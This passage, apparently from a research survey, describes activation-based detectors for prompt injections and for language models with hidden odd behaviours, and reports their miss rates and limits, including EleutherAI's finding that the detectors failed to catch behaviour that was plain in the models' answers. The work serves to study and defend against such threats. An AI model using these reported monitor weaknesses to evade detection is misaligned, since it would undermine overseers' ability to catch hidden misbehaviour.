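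Results also depend on which tokens' hidden states are used. Azov and colleagues tried averaging the hidden states over the whole prompt instead of using only the last token's. On text, the averaged version flagged more than 80% of harmless inputs. On images with Gemma-3, it did slightly better overall than the last-token version and missed only 24% of a set of 140 injections, all of which the last-token version had missed.

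More flexible density models have not helped much so far. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that fit a Gaussian at each layer to a model's activations on trusted inputs, and applies them to models that behave oddly in some situations. In related experiments on Llama 3.1, the research group EleutherAI replaced the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, and separately replaced the raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state with a small number of active features. Both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI called its results discouraging because the detectors could not reliably find the odd behaviour, even though it was unmistakable in the models' answers.
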